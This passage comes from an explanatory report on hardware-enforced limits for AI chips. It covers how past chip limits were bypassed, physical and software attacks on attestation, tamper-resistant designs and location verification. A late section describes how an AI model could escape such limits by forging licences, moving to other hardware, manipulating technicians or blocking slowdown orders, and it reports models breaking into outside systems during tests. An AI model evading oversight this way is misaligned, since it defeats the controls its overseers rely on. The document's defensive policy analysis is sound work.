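Operators may also have honest reasons to want a way around the device. If the gateway fails and blocks all traffic, the chips behind it can't serve customers. Cankaya's example is a group of 256 chips that earns $100,000 a day. A spare gateway with the same limits would keep the service running but would cost more than an emergency bypass cable.

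## How have performance limits built into chips fared so far?

Chipmakers have sold deliberately limited processors, though for commercial or trade reasons and not to make AI safer. Cryptocurrency miners fully defeated one limit on most of Nvidia's affected gaming cards within 15 months. A limit on AI chips for China seems to have stayed in place, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on those chips anyway. Limits that customers can pay to remove are easier to enforce, because few customers have much reason to break them.

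### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many. Miners earn cryptocurrency by making huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. A top gaming card, the RTX 3090, could earn a miner about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021).

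Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that a new card, the RTX 3060, would mine the currency Ethereum at about half speed but run games normally. The limiter, known as Lite Hash Rate, used the card's driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, to detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, a "secure handshake" tied the driver to the chip and to the card's BIOS, its start-up firmware.

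Nvidia said little about how the detection worked. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, inferred from miners' evasion attempts that it combined several checks. These included whether the card had a monitor attached and whether it had only a narrow connection to the computer, as cards in mining machines often do.

Smith and Cutress doubted from the start that the limiter would last. They compared it to copy protection, because miners who cracked one driver could use it on every card. Nvidia also couldn't limit cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the old drivers. Owners of existing AI chips could likewise avoid a firmware limit by refusing to install the update.

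In March 2021, less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself mistakenly released a test driver, version 470.05, that let the card mine at full speed in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature that the card accepted, it had no expiry date, and too many people already had copies. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most large miners used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

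From mid-May, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 or a later release. Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned a fuse in the new chips so that they would not run the old BIOS, and that the new BIOS would not work with the old drivers. The faulty driver was an earlier release but had a higher version number, so a check that only compared version numbers would have accepted it. Cards sold before May could still use the faulty driver.

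Miners soon recovered part of the lost speed on the newer cards too. In August 2021, the mining program NBMiner raised the cards from 50% to 68–70% of their full hash rate (TechPowerUp, *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*, 2021). In one test, an RTX 3060 Ti went from 30 million to 40.5 million guesses per second (Tom's Hardware, *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner*, 2021).

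On 8 May 2022, NiceHash, a large mining software company, restored full mining speed on every limited model except two, which had a newer version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Eleven days later, NiceHash restored 90% of mining speed on those two, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

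Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter the next month. PC Gamer tested the new driver by mining a similar currency on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's speed rose from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second, but by then mining that currency lost money (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

The repaired limiter worked at full strength for about three months and at reduced strength for another nine. That delay was useful to a company trying to get through a temporary shortage, but a limit on AI chips might have to last as long as the chip, which could easily be five years.

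### Recognising the work

The limiter relied on detecting what a program was doing, so miners could try to fool it. In a comment under Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis contrasted this with detecting overclocking (running a processor faster than its normal speed). A chip can easily measure its own clock speed, but he called detecting a program's purpose "an entirely different kind of problem".

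Mining should have been one of the easier workloads to recognise. Another commenter pointed out that changing a currency's algorithm requires a disruptive split in its network, so individual miners were stuck with the algorithm Nvidia was looking for. AI developers can change their models, number formats and training methods whenever they like. Some miners also got full use of their cards by mining Ethereum and a second currency at once, according to PC Gamer. An AI developer could similarly mix training with ordinary use of a model, which is one of the disguises Rahman and Tajdari tested on their detector.

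Ma and Forzani's throttles don't need to detect anything themselves, though whatever triggers them might. Nvidia's dedicated mining cards, launched alongside the limiter, didn't need to detect anything either, because they had no display outputs. A gamer couldn't plug a monitor into one, whatever software it ran.

The faulty driver is a more direct warning for usage licences enforced by firmware. A signature proves who approved a file, but a chipmaker could accidentally sign firmware that left out the licence check. Chips would then accept that firmware and run without a licence. Petrie's design makes chips reject out-of-date firmware, but this would help only after the owner installed a corrected version, and an owner with unlimited use would have no reason to do so.

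### Slower chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that exceeded a performance threshold and could exchange a total of at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting all connections in both directions. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes the rule as covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" this speed, so a limit that software could remove would not have exempted a chip. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Nvidia made its limit permanent, for example by burning fuses.

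Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The H800's links carry 400 GB/s, compared with 900 on the H100, according to DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). If its connection to the wider network matches the H100's 128 GB/s, the total is 528 GB/s, safely under the threshold. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters much more for scientific simulations than for AI.

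DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Each of its main layers contains 256 small networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange a lot of data. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

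DeepSeek's engineers made several changes to reduce the communication or hide it:

- They avoided tensor parallelism during training, since it needs the fastest links. To do without it, they had to find other ways to save memory.
- They scheduled the work so that each chip computed on one batch of data while exchanging results from another. By DeepSeek's account, this hid nearly all of the communication time.
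- They restricted each token to experts on at most four servers instead of eight. A token crossed the network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server passed it on to the right chips. In the worst case this halved the network traffic.
- They sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form instead of 16-bit, which halved that part of the traffic again.

The servers also had one fast network card for each chip, partly to make up for the slower links. Managing all this traffic took up to 20 of each chip's processing units, or about 15% if the H800 has 132 units like the H100. An H100 would also need some of its units for this work. DeepSeek reports no matching run on H100s, so its figures can't be used to work out how much the slower links reduced performance.

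Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all of them in a pretraining run of just under two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations per token, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time.

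Slow links can do more to limit how quickly such a model writes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives a theoretical example in which each chip holds one expert and has a 50 GB/s network connection. Passing a token through each of the model's 61 layers takes at least 242 microseconds, so the whole model needs

61 × 242 microseconds ≈ 14.8 milliseconds per token,

or 67 tokens per second at best. With the 900 GB/s links in one of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, the maximum would be about 1,200. Link speed can therefore act as a crude rate cap on large models of this type, though 67 tokens per second is still more than ten times as fast as a person reads.

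### How the export rules changed

The US government dropped its link-speed test in October 2023, more than a year before V3 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, believed that the chips Nvidia had designed for China could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes this judgement in its explanation of the change. BIS kept the performance threshold and added a second threshold for performance density.

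The rules calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, which largely avoids the number-format problem of the proposed FLOP/s caps. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

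| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Main restricted category |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Main restricted category |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Second category, for chips just below |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Second category, for chips just below |

Officials said the changes would cover both the A800 and the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The density test is meant to block the next workaround, dividing a large chip into smaller ones. If a company divided an H100 into four chips, each would score about 3,960, below the main threshold, but would still have a density of about 19, more than three times the limit. The company would have to divide the H100 into ten pieces to get each one's score below 1,600.

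In an April 2026 survey, Ansari still described export controls based on performance thresholds as the most fully implemented form of hardware-level enforcement. Ansari rated on-chip limits on communication between chips as speculative.

The H800 shows that a limit can stay in place and still fail at its purpose. DeepSeek's papers describe ways to reduce communication between chips, none of which restores the missing link speed. But the limit was very loose compared with the proposed 1 GB/s cap on each chip's traffic out of its pod, so DeepSeek-V3 is not evidence that a much stricter cap would fail.

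It also shows the drawback of fixing a limit at the time of sale. When BIS changed its mind, it could stop further exports but could not slow the chips already in China, and DeepSeek was still using its H800s in 2025. A limit that accepted signed updates could have been tightened, though a bad update could also have loosened it.

### Features that customers pay to unlock

Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences to switch on extra functions in processors they already own. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in commercial use, and RAND compared it to its own proposal for licensing AI chips. Intel's system is good evidence that a licence can change what a working processor does.

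It is much weaker evidence that the locks can resist attack. A company that wants an extra function can pay for it, and breaking the lock would save only the licence fee. Business customers also have contracts with their suppliers and probably wouldn't risk a lawsuit or their technical support to save that fee. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings: attackers spend little and fear discovery, spend heavily but still want to hide, or spend heavily and don't care who knows. Intel's customers mostly belong in the first group.

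A contract offers less protection when breaking it saves more money. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips and connected them to train AI, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service. Under an AI safety limit, a developer that reached its compute cap could not buy permission to continue from Intel or anyone else, so a bypass would be worth as much as the extra computation.

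### What a bypass is worth

| Limit | Where it sat | Had to recognise the work? | Gain from a bypass | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite Hash Rate | Driver, tied to firmware and chip | Yes | At least $2.50 per card per day | Miners defeated it |
| H800 link speed | Chip, probably permanent | No | Faster training, by an unknown amount | DeepSeek designed around it |
| Intel On Demand | Processor, opened by a licence | No | The licence fee | Intel sold it commercially |

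The first estimate uses Smith's figure of about $5 a day in profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 in March 2021. Halving the hash rate would cost the owner at least half of that profit, unless electricity use fell by more than half. A miner with 1,000 cards would lose more than $900,000 a year.

The owner of an AI chip would have far more to gain. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, an H800 earns $48 a day in rent. If it ran at 1% of its normal speed because it lacked a licence, as in RAND's proposal, its owner would lose about $47.50 a day, or 19 times as much as the owner of the RTX 3060. An owner of 100,000 chips would lose nearly $5 million a day.

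AI companies are easier to police than miners, though. NiceHash could announce its bypass and let miners anywhere download it, whereas a company with 100,000 AI chips would probably have to keep a bypass secret.

The mining limiter also failed on so many cards at once because the software that bypassed it was easy to copy. A bypass for a limit in an AI chip's firmware could spread the same way. If the limit were in the chip's circuits, an attacker might have to repeat the physical work on every chip, unless breaking into one revealed a secret that worked on the others.

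## Who could break a hardware limit, and at what cost?

The cheapest attacks on a hardware limit work on thousands of chips at once, usually through a flaw in the firmware or a stolen key. Physical attacks on a chip's circuits cost more because the attacker has to repeat them on every chip. Companies, secret projects and states could attempt either kind, with very different budgets. An AI model acting alone can't physically tamper with the chip, but it may find a way around the limit.

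### A company that owns the chips

Ansari expects companies that want to evade a limit to attack the firmware and licence-checking code and mostly leave the circuits alone. They could also rearrange their work so that a monitor misclassifies it as permitted. These attacks need good programmers but no special equipment, and a firmware flaw found in one chip can be exploited on every chip running the same version.

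A company planning to break a hardware limit would have to tell only a few people, because anyone who knew might report it. Petrie and Aarne suggest the company might buy details of a firmware flaw, preferably one it could pass off as an honest mistake. It might also tamper with a small number of chips and tell inspectors they were lost.

Secure boot blocks the simplest attack, loading altered firmware. But the chip still accepts any signed firmware at or above a minimum version number, so one flawed release can keep working for years. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends raising the minimum once a fix is ready, then requiring each chip to prove that its minimum has been raised. Otherwise owners could keep using the flawed release, as cryptocurrency miners did with Nvidia's faulty driver. The proof is an attestation signed with the chip's key, so it is worthless if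 someone else gets that key.

### Forged attestations for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of server processors. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed data inside Intel's SGX; faked attestations from AMD's SEV-SNP |
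| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Exposed SGX's attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Stole attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; stole a program's signing keys from inside SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are chipmakers' names for their TEEs, and DDR5 is the newer generation of memory. The first two prices come from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of an interposer setup at around $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup from secondhand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

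TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A machine's owner already has that control. Other people might manage a similar attack with only brief access. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers mention rogue technicians and anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery.

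Chuang and colleagues also bypassed Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking into the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that an outside party checks such a system using two signed reports, one from the GPU and one from the processor beside it. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report with a stolen Intel key and paired it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Their system passed the check while running its work without any TEE protection.

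Forged reports could convince a regulator that chips had up-to-date firmware or had used up their old licences, and the regulator might then issue new ones. The reports alone would not unlock a chip that was waiting for a licence. An attacker who has stolen one key can sign false reports on many machines, so this attack is easier to scale than most physical ones. A regulator could limit the damage by keeping a list of individual processors and watching for any that appeared in two places.

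The chipmakers do not plan to fix this. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice for Battering RAM or WireTap. It took the same position on TEE.fail. Intel's newer processors do have an optional mode that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations because physical attacks are "out of scope". Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

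The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with well-guarded buildings, but much less useful when the provider is the suspect. Some AI governance research has the same gap. PAL*M (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of AI models, assumes that nobody attaches an interposer or swaps the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues suggest trusting only processors in places known to be secure. Using this approach to limit AI would require guards or inspectors who don't work for the processors' owner.

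### Attacks published in 2026

Some attacks no longer require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the master secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD had given each firmware version its own signing key, so that someone who broke old firmware could not sign a report for a newer version. But the master secret produces the keys for every version, so an attacker who has it can make a machine with flawed firmware pass as fully updated. The attack requires full control of the machine's software, which the machine's owner has. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, the first generation with this protection.

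Another attack suggests that any limit that relies on a counter may be vulnerable. Windows PCs slow down PIN guessing much as iPhones do, and many store the record of failed guesses in a separate memory chip. On newer PCs, that chip has a counter that is only supposed to go up, which is meant to prevent anyone from restoring an older record. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) defeated the counter on two laptops with a cheap interposer, so failed guesses no longer counted. Trying every four-digit PIN would normally take 69 days, at one guess every ten minutes, but took at most 40 hours with the attack.

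If an AI chip kept its record of used licences in the same kind of memory, its owner might be able to reuse a licence by restoring an old record. Petrie's firmware design would ideally keep the record in on-chip fuses, which this attack doesn't reach. Werling and colleagues told all the affected companies, but none committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

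### A secret project with a billion dollars

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design meant to withstand a secret, non-state project with $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million, leaving $690 million, or about $69,000 per chip, to unlock them.

In Petrie's design, an attacker has to defeat most of a chip's thousands of security blocks. With 10,000 blocks per chip, a $69,000 budget allows about $14 for each block the attacker has to defeat, and that would have to pay for delicate work on expensive machines. The same budget might well be enough to break a chip protected by a single firmware check.

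Petrie goes through the possible attacks and proposes countermeasures to each. Having thousands of blocks helps against only some of them.

| Attack | Main countermeasures | Do thousands of blocks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse an old licence | A new random number for each licence | Only if the blocks generate their numbers differently |
| Run work that avoids the blocks | Audit the layout so that every path goes through several blocks | Yes |
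| Disrupt a check with a voltage change or a laser | Vary the timing of checks; add detectors | Yes |
| Edit the circuits with an ion beam | Put security transistors right beside essential ones | Yes |
| Read secrets out of the chip | Store only a public key, which is not secret | There is no secret to read |
| Add a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audit the design; take sample chips apart | No, every block could have the same backdoor |
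| Break the signature scheme | Use several schemes on each chip | Only if the blocks use different schemes |
| Steal the authoriser's signing key | Require several signatures; use different keys for different batches | No |

Petrie's main argument is that the blocks reverse the usual odds in computer security, where a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once. Suppose an attack on one block succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure ruins the chip. The chance of defeating *n* blocks is then

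*pⁿ*.

Even if each attempt to defeat a block worked 99.9% of the time, an attacker who had to defeat 5,000 blocks would succeed on fewer than 1% of chips. The attacker's odds are better if failures do no damage, because the attacker can then try again. They are much better if one disturbance can affect all the blocks together, so Petrie proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times.

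Editing the circuits is also difficult because the features on advanced AI chips are too small for the most common ion-beam machines to resolve.

Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie proposes. Attackers can already use commercial tools to carry out voltage attacks or try to read a circuit's activity from its power use. Defences against these attacks take up space, and a block of about 40,000 transistors has little room for them. But even at double the size, all 10,000 blocks together would use only 1% of an H100's transistors. The extra design work is probably a bigger obstacle than the space.

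### Secure enclosures

An enclosure around the chip is a barrier the attacker has to get past first. A tamper-evident enclosure might be just a sealed box under constant video surveillance. A tamper-responsive one has sensors that detect a break-in and trigger a response. One common sensor is a mesh of fine wires in the walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Others detect lasers, radiation, or sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

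The response depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep data secret, the enclosure has to erase the data and keys, and also report the break-in so that nobody goes on using a chip that may be compromised. To prevent unauthorised computing, it has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways:

- Capacitors could release a surge of voltage that burns out critical parts. This would be the easiest to add to existing chips.
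- The surge could instead set off thousands of antifuses, tiny links that high voltage permanently connects, in a chip designed to stop working when that happens.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface could destroy it with heat, though this is more experimental.

The chip could also derive a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's walls and use it to decrypt the firmware. Breaking through a wall would destroy the key, and the design needs no battery. But if one employee of the chipmaker leaked a copy of the firmware, attackers could use it to restart every chip they had broken into.

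IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest rating for tamper resistance under a US government standard. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, nobody had publicly broken the current models, although someone had broken an older IBM model.

AI chips are harder to enclose because they get so hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. False alarms would also be expensive if each one destroyed a chip. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably get through even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

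### A state that cheats in secret

States can afford laboratories that take chips apart layer by layer and edit individual circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor is a more serious threat, because a state that adds one during design or manufacture can compromise an entire production run.

States that join a treaty may also help design the hardware that enforces it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a state that steers the designers towards an enclosure with a weakness to one kind of laser. A state might also plant a flaw that causes hard-to-trace errors in a rival's chips. They compare this sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

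Tamper-evident seals can catch a state that breaks into many chips. If it has opened a fraction *f* of its enclosures and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one broken seal is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

Suppose the state has 100,000 chips and has unlocked 10,000 of them. Checking 50 chips at random would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. If it had unlocked only 100 chips, the chance would fall to 5%, but 100 chips are too few for a frontier training run. Stealing a model's weights is different, because access to one device may be enough.

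The calculation assumes that seals always reveal a break-in. Some Cold War seals apparently did not, but defeating thousands of seals in a building full of cameras would be difficult. Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence as the security standard for AI treaties, similar to how international inspectors monitor nuclear sites.

### A state that leaves openly

Seals cannot stop a government that has announced its withdrawal from a treaty and accepted the consequences. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a government might assign thousands of experts to find a weakness, then turn the attack into a routine process for all its chips.

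Usage licences would help for a while, since the chips would stop when their allowances ran out. But the engineers could now work directly on the mechanism that enforced the licences, without having to hide the damage. Only a tamper-responsive enclosure penalises the act of opening the box, because the state then loses the chip.

Even this might only delay a determined government. If it had 100,000 chips, it could destroy 1,000 of them while learning how to open the enclosures and still have 99% left. Other governments would have time to respond while it learned, though how much time is unknown.

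### Stolen signing keys

Someone with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences that the chips would accept as genuine, without physical access to any chip. The chipmaker's firmware key is just as valuable, since a thief could use it to sign firmware that leaves out the limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* notes that an employee could slip a backdoor into an official release, so an attacker might not need to steal the key.

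The best protection is to require several signatures, for example from two-thirds of a group of regulators, so that one stolen key is useless by itself. The signers can also keep their keys in tamper-resistant devices and use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, a thief who got everything needed to license one batch could unlock only 50,000 chips.

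Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into their wiring, so neither an attacker nor the regulator can replace it. If thieves stole enough keys to issue licences, the regulator could do little except try to take the affected chips out of use.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Signatures also fail if someone can forge them without the key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography that can't be removed by fixing a program's code. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

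The two companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an older signature scheme. The announcement leaves open whether ECDSA is affected. If it is, anyone who rediscovered the method could forge licences for every block that relied on ECDSA, even if there were thousands.

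A scheme built into a chip's circuits stays there for the life of the chip, whereas websites can switch to new algorithms with a software update. A limit in firmware is easier to change, but the chip's first check of its firmware at startup may still depend on circuits that no update can alter.

Petrie anticipated this risk and recommended mixing several schemes on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. If 4,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks used a broken scheme, the other 6,000 would still keep the chip locked. Some blocks could instead share a secret key with the authoriser. This avoids public-key mathematics but gives attackers a secret to look for, so each block would need a different key. After the December announcement, a new chip whose limit depended entirely on an older signature scheme would be hard to justify.

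Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warned that thieves could copy encrypted model weights and store them until someone found a way to decrypt them. Switching to better encryption later would not protect the stolen copy.

### What an AI model could do

If a limit has no software controls, as with Ma and Forzani's throttles, a model running on the chip has no command to switch it off. This protection depends on keeping everything the limit needs inside the limit's own circuits.

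The GPU's main memory would be a bad place to store a limit's count or keys. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack in which ordinary code on a GPU gained control over memory belonging to other programs. The attack used Rowhammer, which changes stored data through electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. In one test, it recovered a private key from Nvidia's post-quantum cryptography software in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The stronger cryptography didn't protect the key, because the attacker read it directly from memory.

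Usage licences may also create an opening because the chip has to accept messages from outside. A model that controlled the host could submit a licence, but it would need a valid signature. Constantin reports that AI models found the weaknesses announced in December, so a future model might be able to forge a signature by mathematics alone.

A model could also avoid the limit by moving to other hardware. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. It also noted OpenAI's disclosure that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

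In September, Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed this case. A wider search of 481 million found no others. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

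None of these incidents involved a hardware limit, and breaking into a computer is easier than moving a large model onto it and running it there. But they show that models can reach external computers even when their operators believe this is impossible. A limit on one chip would not restrict a copy running on another chip, or a program the model had left on someone else's server.

A model might also get around the limit by persuading or tricking a technician into reconnecting a cable, moving its weights to an unrestricted machine or approving a licence. Requiring several people to approve such changes would make this harder, especially if they worked for different organisations.

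The model could also attack whatever triggers the limit, by fooling a detector or breaking into the computers of the authority that sends the orders. If the chip runs at full speed until it receives an order to slow down, the model only has to block the order. If the chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running, blocking messages would stop the chip, so the model would have to obtain or forge a licence.

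## Who would control the limits, and how do they fit into wider compute governance?

If a chip needs a licence to keep running, whoever signs the licence can stop the chip. Governments have not agreed who should have that power. For now they rely mostly on export rules and reporting duties. The hardware measure closest to becoming law is a US bill that would help officials locate exported chips but would not limit what the chips do.

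Limits enforced by the chip are one part of compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. Governments like the approach because large training runs use too much electricity to hide easily, only a few companies make the chips, and computation can be counted.

### Which measures are ready?

Ansari divides the 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring how people use computing power, six for verifying what developers say about their use, and seven for enforcing rules. The readiness ratings run from "currently deployable", where production systems or working prototypes exist, to "speculative", where only a concept exists. Different versions of some mechanisms get different ratings.

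| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring | Inspections | Export controls, refusal of cloud service, reporting of large training runs |
| Needs engineering | Customer identity checks, location checks in software, chip registry | Attestation with existing TEEs | Limits on networking inside data centres |
| Needs research | Secure FLOP counting on the chip | Proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG records | Off-switches, remote slowdown, licences enforced by the chip |
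| Speculative | – | Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Link limits built into the chip |

The enforcement measures usable now act on people and companies. For example, an official can refuse an export licence, or a cloud company can close an account. Measures to restrain a chip that an uncooperative owner already has still need research or exist only as ideas.

This is a particular problem for treaties. A domestic regulator can fine a company or search its offices, but rival states would have to rely much more on the hardware. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure metering and off-switches, are the least mature. For remote disablement, Ansari rates the technology as needing research and the politics as speculative, which is the worse rating.

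### How a signed reply limits distance

Location verification is much closer to use. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after time *t* shows that

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

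Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 km, so it can't be in Hainan, the Chinese island province nearly 1,900 km away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer than 1,500 km, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. The reply time also includes the time the chip spends signing, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit.

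A slow reply proves much less. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes parts of southern China, but a busy network could cause the same delay. An owner can easily delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but a smuggler needs to make it seem closer, which is harder.

Transformer notes that satellite positioning would not work as well as timing, because GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls. Timing also reveals less about the owner, since it shows only a rough area.

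The timing is hard to fake, but the chip's identity may be easier. If a smuggler extracts the signing key and copies it to a computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer the server while the chip runs in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by measurable features of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The missed checks might prompt an investigation, but the chip would keep computing.

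### Would tracking catch smugglers?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers may have taken more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators may not have found every scheme. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, which makes smuggling easier.

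CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares ways of checking where chips have gone. The criteria were accuracy, security, repeatability and whether outsiders could verify the method. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation fell short on security, and some had other problems too.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. But a timed reply can only raise a suspicion, which someone still has to check by visiting the building, so CSET recommends using both.

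The cost looks manageable. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmark servers. CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial". It expects tracking to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds serious shortcomings, which it thinks policymakers have given too little attention.

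CSET recommends that BIS, the US export-control agency, let companies choose their own methods at first and consider requiring a single method after a test period. One organisation should track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. An independent party should run the servers, because a chipmaker might not want to report its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Timed replies are one option, but Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead. Rehman objects that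 "periodic" audits need not be random. A smuggler who knew the date could, for instance, borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

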